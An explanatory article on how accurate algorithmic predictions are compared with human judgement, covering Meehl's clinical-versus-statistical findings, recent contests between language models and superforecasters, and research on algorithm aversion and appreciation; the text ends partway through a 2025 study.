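# Trust in algorithmic predictions, and doubt about the people who build the models

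## What is an algorithmic prediction, and how accurate is it compared with human judgement?

An algorithmic prediction is an estimate that comes from a fixed rule or a fitted model rather than from a person's judgement of the individual case. Banks use such predictions to estimate whether a borrower will repay, weather services to forecast rain, hospitals to find patients who may soon get worse, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence. People can make all of these estimates too, and often still do. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the mid-twentieth century. They have usually found the formulas to be at least as accurate as the experts, though many experts have refused to believe this.

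The simplest kind of algorithmic prediction is a points score, which anyone can work out on paper. Suppose a college wants to predict which first-year students will leave before their second year. It gives a student one point for failing a course in the first term, one for missing more than a fifth of classes, and one for working over 20 hours a week. If 30% of past students with two points did not stay for a second year, the college forecasts a 30% chance that a new student with two points will leave.

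A fitted statistical model replaces the equal points with weights calculated from past records. In a logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the college's result might be:

score = −3 + 1.4 × (failed a course) + 1.1 × (missed classes) + 0.5 × (long working hours)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true of the student and 0 if not. The probability of leaving is 1 / (1 + e^−score). A student who failed a course and works long hours scores −1.1, which gives a probability of 25%. One who failed a course and missed classes scores −0.5, which gives 38%. The points score gives both students a probability of 30%.

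Machine-learning systems use the same kind of records, but with far more variables and far fewer assumptions about how those variables combine. One common method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, fits each tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. The finished model may include a pattern that nobody wrote down, for instance that long working hours matter only for students with a long commute. Nobody can recalculate a forecast on paper, or easily see why it came out as it did. With all three methods, the model builders still chose the outcome to predict, the records, the form of the model and the level of risk at which the college steps in.

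### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a source whose answer may be wrong. Reliance is what a person does with a prediction, whether they follow, adjust or ignore it. Trust and reliance often don't match. A nurse may have little trust in a risk score but follow it because the hospital's rules require it, and a fund manager may praise a model and then trade on a hunch.

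Algorithm aversion means giving a prediction less weight because it comes from an algorithm, when an equal or worse prediction from a human would get more. Algorithm appreciation means giving a prediction more weight for the same reason. Both terms describe the effect of the source, so ignoring a bad model or ignoring everyone's advice does not count as aversion. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the chance that the prediction is right.

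For numerical estimates, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

With a first estimate of 40, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Some people overshoot the advice, which gives a weight above 1, or move away from it, which gives a weight below 0. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, set such values to 1 and 0 respectively.

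Logg and colleagues explain that when advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the best general policy is to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, which makes their estimates less accurate than averaging would. A weight of 0.3 on a model's forecast is therefore not by itself evidence of algorithm aversion, because people give each other's advice about the same weight.

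People should give more than half the weight to advice that is more accurate than their own estimate. If the errors of person and model are independent and neither is biased, the best weight on the model is the person's mean squared error divided by the sum of the two mean squared errors. For example, if the person's mean squared error is 9 and the model's is 3, the person should give the model a weight of 9/12, or 0.75. Weighting the two equally, which is sensible with a colleague, would then give the model too little weight.

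### Scoring a forecast

All of this presupposes some way to tell which source is better. For forecasts in the form of probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the events. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on the same four events:

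| Event | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared error | Forecaster B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Monday | yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Home team wins | no | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bill passes | yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Share price rises | no | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.125** | | **0.168** |

B was closer on three events out of four and still has the worse score, because squaring makes one confident mistake expensive.

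Four events are far too few to show whether A is the better forecaster. Even 50 may be too few. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with added noise beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments of that size. A Brier score also means little on its own, because anyone can get close to zero by forecasting events that are almost certain, such as sunrises. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, forecasting skill can only be measured by comparing forecasters with each other. Both problems seriously affect the recent contests between people and language models.

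### Clinicians against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine a given set of facts about a person, such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings, into a forecast. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later review of his work, the book put this question at the centre of applied psychology. Grove and Meehl describe two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method is informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. The mechanical method is a formal procedure such as an equation.

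Human impressions, such as the interviewer's ratings in that list, can go into the equation along with everything else. The comparison is only between a person and an equation as ways of combining the information. Parole is a typical case. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how a state board in Pennsylvania considers offenders with maximum terms of two years or more for release once they have served half. Board members could read the file and form a view, or someone could put the same file through a formula.

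Meehl had about 20 comparisons, a small and uneven body of evidence, and in all but one of them the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. The result held as more studies were done. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical prediction in 6–16%. Meehl put the clinicians' share lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

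In around half of the studies, neither side had a substantial lead, so people exaggerate when they describe the result as a rout. The algorithms' average advantage was 10%, which means a good clinician could still sometimes do better. But even a tie favours the algorithm, because experts cost more and take longer. The advantage also did not depend much on the kind of task or the judges' experience, so an organisation that believes its own experts would do better needs evidence.

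In 1979 the American psychologist Robyn Dawes offered an explanation of why an equation can beat an experienced expert. A regression calculates the weights that best fit the past data, and Dawes tried much cruder ones. He gave every factor the same weight, or drew the weights at random, fixing only their direction (a failed exam counts against the student, a good grade in favour). These "improper" linear models still tended to beat the experts. When several factors overlap and each counts in the right direction, changing the weights barely changes which cases rank highest. For the same reason, the college's crude points score would rank most students much as the regression does.

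Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. An expert may reach different answers from the same file on different days, because mood, fatigue or the previous case has changed how they weigh the facts, whereas a formula gives the same answer each time. Bishop and Trout, two philosophers who build a theory of good reasoning on this literature, even recommend that experts sometimes use a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to decide their cases, and ignore most of the evidence.

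According to Logg and colleagues, the discussion section of Meehl's book may contain the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms. It records how sceptical the experts were when researchers showed them the findings. A person who wants the more accurate answer and has only the information the formula uses should normally take the formula's number. Yet many people with good reason to want the accurate answer do not.

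### Broken legs

The words "and nothing else" matter in that sentence, because a person may know something the equation leaves out. Meehl saw this difficulty from the start, and his example of it became the standard one. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the estimate at 90%. The equation has no variable for a broken leg, and it could hardly have one, since too few professors in the past records broke a leg on the day for anyone to estimate a weight.

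In a good broken-leg case, the fact is plain enough to need no interpretation, rare enough that the model builders left it out, and close to certain in its effect on the outcome. "He seemed tired on the phone" meets none of these conditions, though it may feel just as decisive to the person who spoke to him. For a yes-or-no forecast, setting the formula aside improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of those cases. If the formula is right in nine cases out of ten overall, the person needs to be very selective about exceptions.

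The few studies that the clinicians won fit this picture fairly well. Grove and Meehl found that these studies did not come from any single field or type of clinician. They attributed the results partly to chance, since a few odd results will turn up among 136 studies, and partly to the clinicians having had more data than the formula. An expert who wins with extra facts isn't necessarily better at combining facts, and the formula might win if it had the same facts.

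However well a formula combines information, it also needs past cases that resemble the new one. A college with ten years of student records can easily meet this requirement. But a question such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by March has no table of similar cases to fit a model to, and for most of the seventy years after Meehl's book, people rather than models answered such questions.

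### Language models against human forecasters

That changed with large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and which can answer questions in words. A model asked for the probability of an event will give a number. The better forecasting systems build a program around the model. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning before it settles on a final figure.

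The human standard in these contests is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of a system's overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms where people bet on or forecast events. In an earlier round, reported in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081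 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The median forecast of the general public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by about 0.039 to 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur about 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. It was also the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions, where looking things up quickly helps less.

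Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but several of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* explains that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. The AI systems answer different, later questions, so comparing the scores requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time and has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The human baseline also includes few market questions. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the published data, counts 57 resolved ones, which have the same weight in the overall score as 521 dataset questions.

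The machines also benefit from chance here, because the same analysis found 572 separate entries in the published forecasts, and with that many attempts a few will beat a fixed threshold by luck. One of the superforecasters in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised the same objection.

A more serious objection is that these systems may be copying human forecasts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. A system that repeats the market price will be accurate whenever the market is, but it is relying on the traders' judgement. Nobody has shown how much the current leading systems copy market prices.

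Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the stale baseline. Each season it sets a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, against a team of the ten best bots on identical questions, and it hides the Pros' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for every season. Zero would mean equal performance, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

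| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The Pros have come out ahead in all six comparisons with bots. Good Judgment cites Metaculus for a human lead "by a large margin", which was a fair description up to mid-2025 but not of 2026. The Pros' lead in spring was too small to confirm, though Metaculus warned against reading it as a tie. The result rested on 99 questions and was compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Individual rankings still favour people somewhat. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

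Newspapers reported the result of a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone and which Metaculus (2026) calls its most popular human tournament. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third. In September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that edition. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning AI and estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

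A result in the Cup is only a rough measure of forecasting skill. The Cup has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so whoever wins has probably been lucky as well as good. Of the ten best human entrants in spring, only two were in the top ten again midway through the summer edition. Entrants also differ in how many questions they answer. In the spring Cup an off-the-shelf Claude model finished 33rd among 1,130 people, but *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests, even though he works with the AI company Preseen and had an incentive to claim more.

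The 2026 results put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters, but not ahead of them, on short-range questions with a clear answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will never have much of a lead in forecasting geopolitical events, because trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. Parity is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI that is still improving and will later pull ahead, so the next year or two of results should be more informative than the last. Even at parity, AI can save people who need forecasts time and money. The Hindustan Times reports that a superforecaster team can cost over $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

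These contests differ from Meehl's, in which clinicians and formulas generally worked from the same file. Today's forecasters find their own information. Human forecasters often use AI to do this, and AI systems can read prices set by human traders. The results therefore show whether people or AI systems forecast better with the information and tools they use, but not which are better at combining the same set of facts.

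There is also least evidence on the questions that decision-makers care most about. The Cup covers four months, and competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them over years. They also find it harder to answer conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first (for example, a rise in crime if a city cuts its police budget). The Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the top superforecasters.

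## Do people trust algorithmic predictions less than human ones?

Sometimes they do, but less often than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. People who know nothing about a model's record tend to prefer its forecasts to another person's, and often to their own. Many stop preferring the model once they have seen it make mistakes, even if the human forecaster made bigger ones. The answer also depends on whether researchers ask people what they think of algorithms or pay them to bet on one.

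Much of the argument goes back to two papers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people abandoned a model for a less accurate human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people followed identical advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. Each team got its result several times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

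### Watching a model make mistakes

In their first study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants read the application data of real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking gave equal weight to grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data and told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built it.

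They then assigned participants at random to four groups:

- The control group went straight to the paid part of the study.
- The human group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each one.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true result.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the true result beside each of their own.

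Everyone then made ten forecasts. Each forecast that counted paid a dollar if it was within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so the average bonus would have been $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not have the same effect on people's willingness to use their own forecasts. Across all five studies in the paper, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better, but people who had seen both were still among the least likely to choose the model.

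The participants' own estimates make this choice look odder. The control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. The model-and-human group guessed 37%, which was closer to the true rate of about 18% implied by the bonuses. But they guessed only 32% for themselves, when their true rate was about 14%. Watching the model had given people a more accurate picture of it. On average they still rated it slightly above themselves, yet most people who had seen it perform bet on the human.

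Dietvorst and colleagues then tried a task in which people's errors were almost twice the model's. Participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as each state's population and number of major airports. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was smaller than in the business-school study. The published test statistics convert to a correlation (0 means no connection) between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model of 0.38 in the business-school study, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies.

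The second airline study was a direct replication of the 410-person experiment, this time with 1,036 people. The researchers ran it because they had found weaker results in some similar earlier studies, and the effect held. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, most of those who had seen it err still chose it (55%), compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

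People's pride in their own judgement cannot explain the whole effect. In the last study, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first business-school study. Those who had seen both perform were again less likely to choose the model, with a correlation of 0.23.

### The same advice with two labels

Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same number as advice, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guess. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

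The label made a clear difference to the weight of advice, and it did so in several other experiments too:

| Task | Weight when labelled human | Weight when labelled algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight; advice from past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a man's weight; advice from one other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
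| Visual estimate; one person's guess, or a calculation from 314 people's | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The researchers chose dating as the most subjective topic they could think of, and people still gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and accurate predictions improved their chance of winning $100. The academics expected people to give the human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than those of graduate students.

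In the last row of the table, the two pieces of advice differed in quality, and participants knew it. The ideal weight is about 0.5 for one person's guess and close to 1 for a calculation that pools 314 guesses, because one more guess adds almost nothing to the pool. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the individual, but they still trusted it too little. The weight they gave was 0.66 below the ideal for the algorithm and only 0.26 below for the individual.

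Logg and colleagues recruited 70 professionals who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again relied more on advice labelled as algorithmic, but the professionals relied little on any advice, whatever its label. Members of the public who received "algorithmic" advice ended up with better Brier scores than the professionals who did. But this comparison rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was a 12% chance of something that then happened.

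### How both results can be true

The most important difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the advice was. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups didn't learn this either, and they either preferred the model or showed no clear preference. The 2015 paper is about how people react after seeing errors, but Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers have cited it as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

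Logg and colleagues checked this by rerunning the control condition of the airline task with 403 new people. The task came from the paper that named algorithm aversion, and participants in this condition had seen no errors. Of those choosing between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the model's, as did 66% of those choosing between the model's estimate and their own.

Both situations are common outside the laboratory. Anyone with a weather app can see when it is wrong. But a company that uses a model to screen job applicants never learns how the rejected ones would have done, and no one can check a forecast of the climate in 2050 for decades. The aversion reported in 2015 should be a problem mainly where a model's mistakes are frequent and easy to see.

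In the rerun, the share of participants choosing the model was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was a stranger's. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms in such a choice is therefore ordinary overconfidence, which people would also show towards a human adviser.

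People may also be choosing between an algorithm and an expert. In a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. It is hard to call this a mistake without knowing which was more accurate. Logg and colleagues mostly compared algorithms with ordinary participants, and it is easier to believe that an algorithm would outperform them than an expert.

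The two teams also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people pick one forecaster and discard the other, whereas the weight of advice measures how far people move their own estimates toward the advice. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a stranger's 0.30 appreciates algorithms by the second measure. But if they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, they might well keep their own, which they gave a weight of 0.55.

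Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that this difference in method may explain another contradiction. When people forecast from a set of facts about each case, as in the business-school task, they tend to prefer the algorithm if they get no feedback and the human if they do. Studies of time series, in which people extend a run of past figures such as monthly sales, have found the reverse. But the first kind of study had asked people to choose a forecaster, while the time-series studies had given them advice. So seeing outcomes does not always turn people against algorithms. Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment in which people kept agreeing with a computer "expert system" after seeing it make mistakes.

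Trust also depends on whose decision it is. A participant who rejects the better forecaster loses money, but a bystander can demand human judgement without losing any. Dietvorst and colleagues cite work by Shaffer and others showing that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. A doctor who would happily use a diagnostic program might think less of their own doctor for using one. Researchers can therefore find appreciation of algorithms when they study decision-makers and aversion when they study bystanders, even among the same kind of people.

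Stated preferences are an even weaker guide to behaviour. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found in two studies that people's preference for one source did not predict whether or how they used its advice. Similarly, in the 2015 experiments, most participants who said they were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. So if most people in a survey say they prefer human forecasters, that tells us little about how they would use a model's prediction.

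### What the pooled studies found

Three meta-analyses in 2025 each combined well over a hundred studies. They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). Here a negative d means that people favoured humans over AI, and a positive d means the reverse. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that a randomly chosen response to a human will be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 56% of the time, and a d of −0.50 means that this will happen about 64% of the time.

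*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) reviewed choices between AI and humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered consumers' thoughts, feelings and behaviour. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled measures of how willing people were to accept AI as a substitute for a person.

| Review | Effect sizes | People | Result |
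|---|---|---|---|
| *AI aversion or appreciation?* | 442 | 82,078 | d = 0.27 under two conditions, otherwise −0.50 |
| *Not all AI is created equal* | 440 | 76,142 | d = −0.21 on average |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | over 119,000 | a small, decreasing reluctance |

In Qin and colleagues' review, people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans at the task and saw no need to treat each case individually. Air traffic forecasts probably meet both conditions for most people, while psychotherapy may meet neither. When AI seemed more capable but people wanted individual treatment, they still preferred humans (d = −0.43 after eight outlying results were removed). Sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were did not predict when people would prefer AI.

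This rule is useful but rough. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study would probably fall. For tasks that meet both conditions, the 80% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a study of a task where people are expected to prefer AI could still find mild aversion.

The −0.50 also includes many tasks at which people thought AI was worse than humans. If they were right, preferring a human was good judgement rather than algorithm aversion. Some of the experiments in the review's 83 articles weren't about predictions, but about restaurant robots, self-driving cars and news stories written by computers.

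The reviews reached conflicting conclusions about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that consumers reacted worst to AI with a body. Differences in the tasks and outcomes studied may explain the conflict, but nobody has established this. The conflict matters little for predictions, since forecasts usually appear as numbers on a screen.

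Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour, a result that is relevant to forecasting. It is consistent with the 2015 participants who rated the model as highly as the human but then bet on the human. Surveys can therefore make people look more willing to rely on AI than they are.

### Is aversion fading?

Zehnle and colleagues analysed two decades of experiments and found that consumers' aversion to AI had weakened to close to zero in the most recent years. Judgements of AI's competence and performance improved most. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies, so artificial set-ups may explain some of the aversion reported in the older literature. Li and colleagues also found that reluctance was falling. Both reviews draw on the marketing literature and probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker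 evidence than two independent findings would be.

A trend across different experiments can mislead, because an experiment from 2008 and one from 2024 might differ in the task, the country and the kind of AI as well as the date. Repeating one experiment unchanged every few years would be a better test. Qin and colleagues' review provides little evidence about the period since ChatGPT, because it lists no articles dated after 2022. Qin and colleagues also found stronger aversion in countries with more internet use and higher levels of education. This is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity with technology reduced aversion, but countries differ in too many ways for it to be strong evidence.

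Some recent experiments have found no aversion to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, recruited 349 people in the United Kingdom in March 2025 and showed each person answers to five economics questions. Some read that economists had written the answers, others read that AI chatbots had, and a control group was not told the source. All three groups saw the same answers, and participants earned 50p for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

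Antoniou wanted to separate two possible sources of aversion: a belief that algorithms are less able, and a plain dislike of them. In her model,

aversion = p / (p + s) × (belief about humans' ability − belief about algorithms' ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Here p is the precision (one divided by the variance) of what people believe in advance about the quality of an answer, and s is the precision of what they can see in the answer itself. Suppose someone expects humans to score 10 points higher than algorithms and has an extra dislike of algorithms worth 2 points. If p and s are equal, aversion is 0.5 × 10 + 2, or 7 points. If the answer is easy to check, so that s is nine times p, aversion falls to 0.1 × 10 + 2, or 3 points. Evidence can reduce only the part of aversion that comes from belief.

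Half the participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and half got questions that called for judgement, where Antoniou expected aversion to appear. She found no statistically clear difference between "economists" and "chatbots" with either kind of question. For the mathematical questions, a further test indicated that the two were practically equal.

However, the test was fairly lenient. It allowed a gap of 1.5 on a score that moves by 2 whenever a participant changes their verdict on one answer, so it could have missed a bias worth half an answer out of five. There was no such test for the questions of judgement, where the only evidence is that groups of fewer than 70 people didn't clearly differ. The experiment is decent evidence against a large aversion, but it can't rule out a small one.

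Other studies that Antoniou cites had similar results. Germann and Merkle (2023) found that investors cared about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as their financial intermediary. Buchanan and Hickman (2024) found that readers who knew whether a human or an AI had written a text were equally sceptical of both. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) had more mixed results. Information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, but they still relied on it too little.

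Antoniou's result does not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 result, because her participants got no feedback until the end. This put them in much the same position as the 2015 control groups, who also showed no aversion. People may well have grown more comfortable with AI in general and still drop a particular model after watching it fail. The falling averages in the meta-analyses are good evidence that people have grown more comfortable, but they do not show whether people have become more forgiving of mistakes.

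Researchers have also run versions of these experiments on language models, which increasingly have to weigh predictions from people and other programs. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, as people had for most tasks in an earlier study. They then showed the models ten past predictions from each source, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one source. The human and the algorithm were the better forecaster equally often, but the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or reoffending.

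Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared, and the models were much better at picking the forecaster with the stronger record. Their bets still slightly favoured the algorithm.

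## Why do people turn down a forecast that is better than their own?

People turn down better forecasts partly because they tend to overrate their own. But in the 2015 experiments, participants who had watched the model rated it slightly above themselves on average, and most still bet on the human. Researchers have proposed at least six further explanations. People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, think that a task needs human feeling, or believe that their own case is unusual. They may also overestimate how well they understand human experts, misread cues such as speed, or worry about blame and control. Some explanations have much better evidence than others, and none accounts for every refusal.

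### Harsher judgement of a machine's mistakes

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, an expectation psychologists call a perfect automation schema. Someone who holds it may decide that a navigation app is useless after one slow route, but blame traffic when a taxi driver takes a slow route. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes how people take an algorithm's error as evidence of a basic fault and a person's error as a result of circumstances.

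The same schema can make people too trusting. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) explains that some users who expect perfection hardly question an algorithm and give its visible errors too little weight. A theory that predicts both reactions is hard to test unless it also predicts who will react in which way.

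Few people seem to expect algorithms to be perfect. For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people representative of the German population. They asked how often algorithms make mistakes when they score credit, predict reoffending, select job applicants or assess health behaviour. On average, people expected about one decision in four to be wrong. Some respondents answered the same questions about human experts, except the one on credit scoring, and overall they expected about as many errors from experts as from algorithms.

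Respondents wanted error rates 14 to 21 percentage points below those they expected from algorithms. For reoffending, their answers implied that, on average, they required an algorithm to be right about at least 91% of the people it flags. But they did not consistently demand more of algorithms than of experts, so high standards alone can't explain a preference for human judgement. The survey doesn't show how respondents would have reacted to an actual mistake, which is what turned people against the model in 2015.

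### The chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose a different explanation that doesn't assume people expect perfection. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that they care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss, but much less about the difference between a large miss and a slightly larger one.

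Suppose a model and a person both forecast the temperature, and that a user's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error:

| Forecaster | Error in degrees | Average error | Average squared error | Average dissatisfaction (square root of error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 every day | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Person | 0 on four days in ten, 9 on the other six | 5.4 | 48.6 | 1.8 |

A user may prefer a person's forecast even when a model is better on average and never badly wrong. Model builders usually choose the model that minimises squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, so their models may avoid the mistakes that users mind least.

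Diminishing sensitivity also makes a model's advantage seem smaller when outcomes are hard to predict. For the same user, cutting an error from 2 degrees to 0 reduces dissatisfaction by 1.4, while cutting it from 12 to 10 reduces it by only 0.3. Dietvorst and Bharti tested their account in nine studies with 4,820 people. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, where both worked, describes how they varied the uncertainty of a forecasting task and let people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. People chose their own forecasts more often as the task became more uncertain, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect.

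*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) shows more directly how much the pattern of errors matters. Dietvorst asked 501 people to predict the output of a "number machine", which combined three numbers by a fixed formula and then added or subtracted 1 at random. Half the participants saw a model that ignored the random step, so it was always off by 1. The other half saw a model that guessed the random step, so it was right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Both models had an average error of 1 and the same expected payment.

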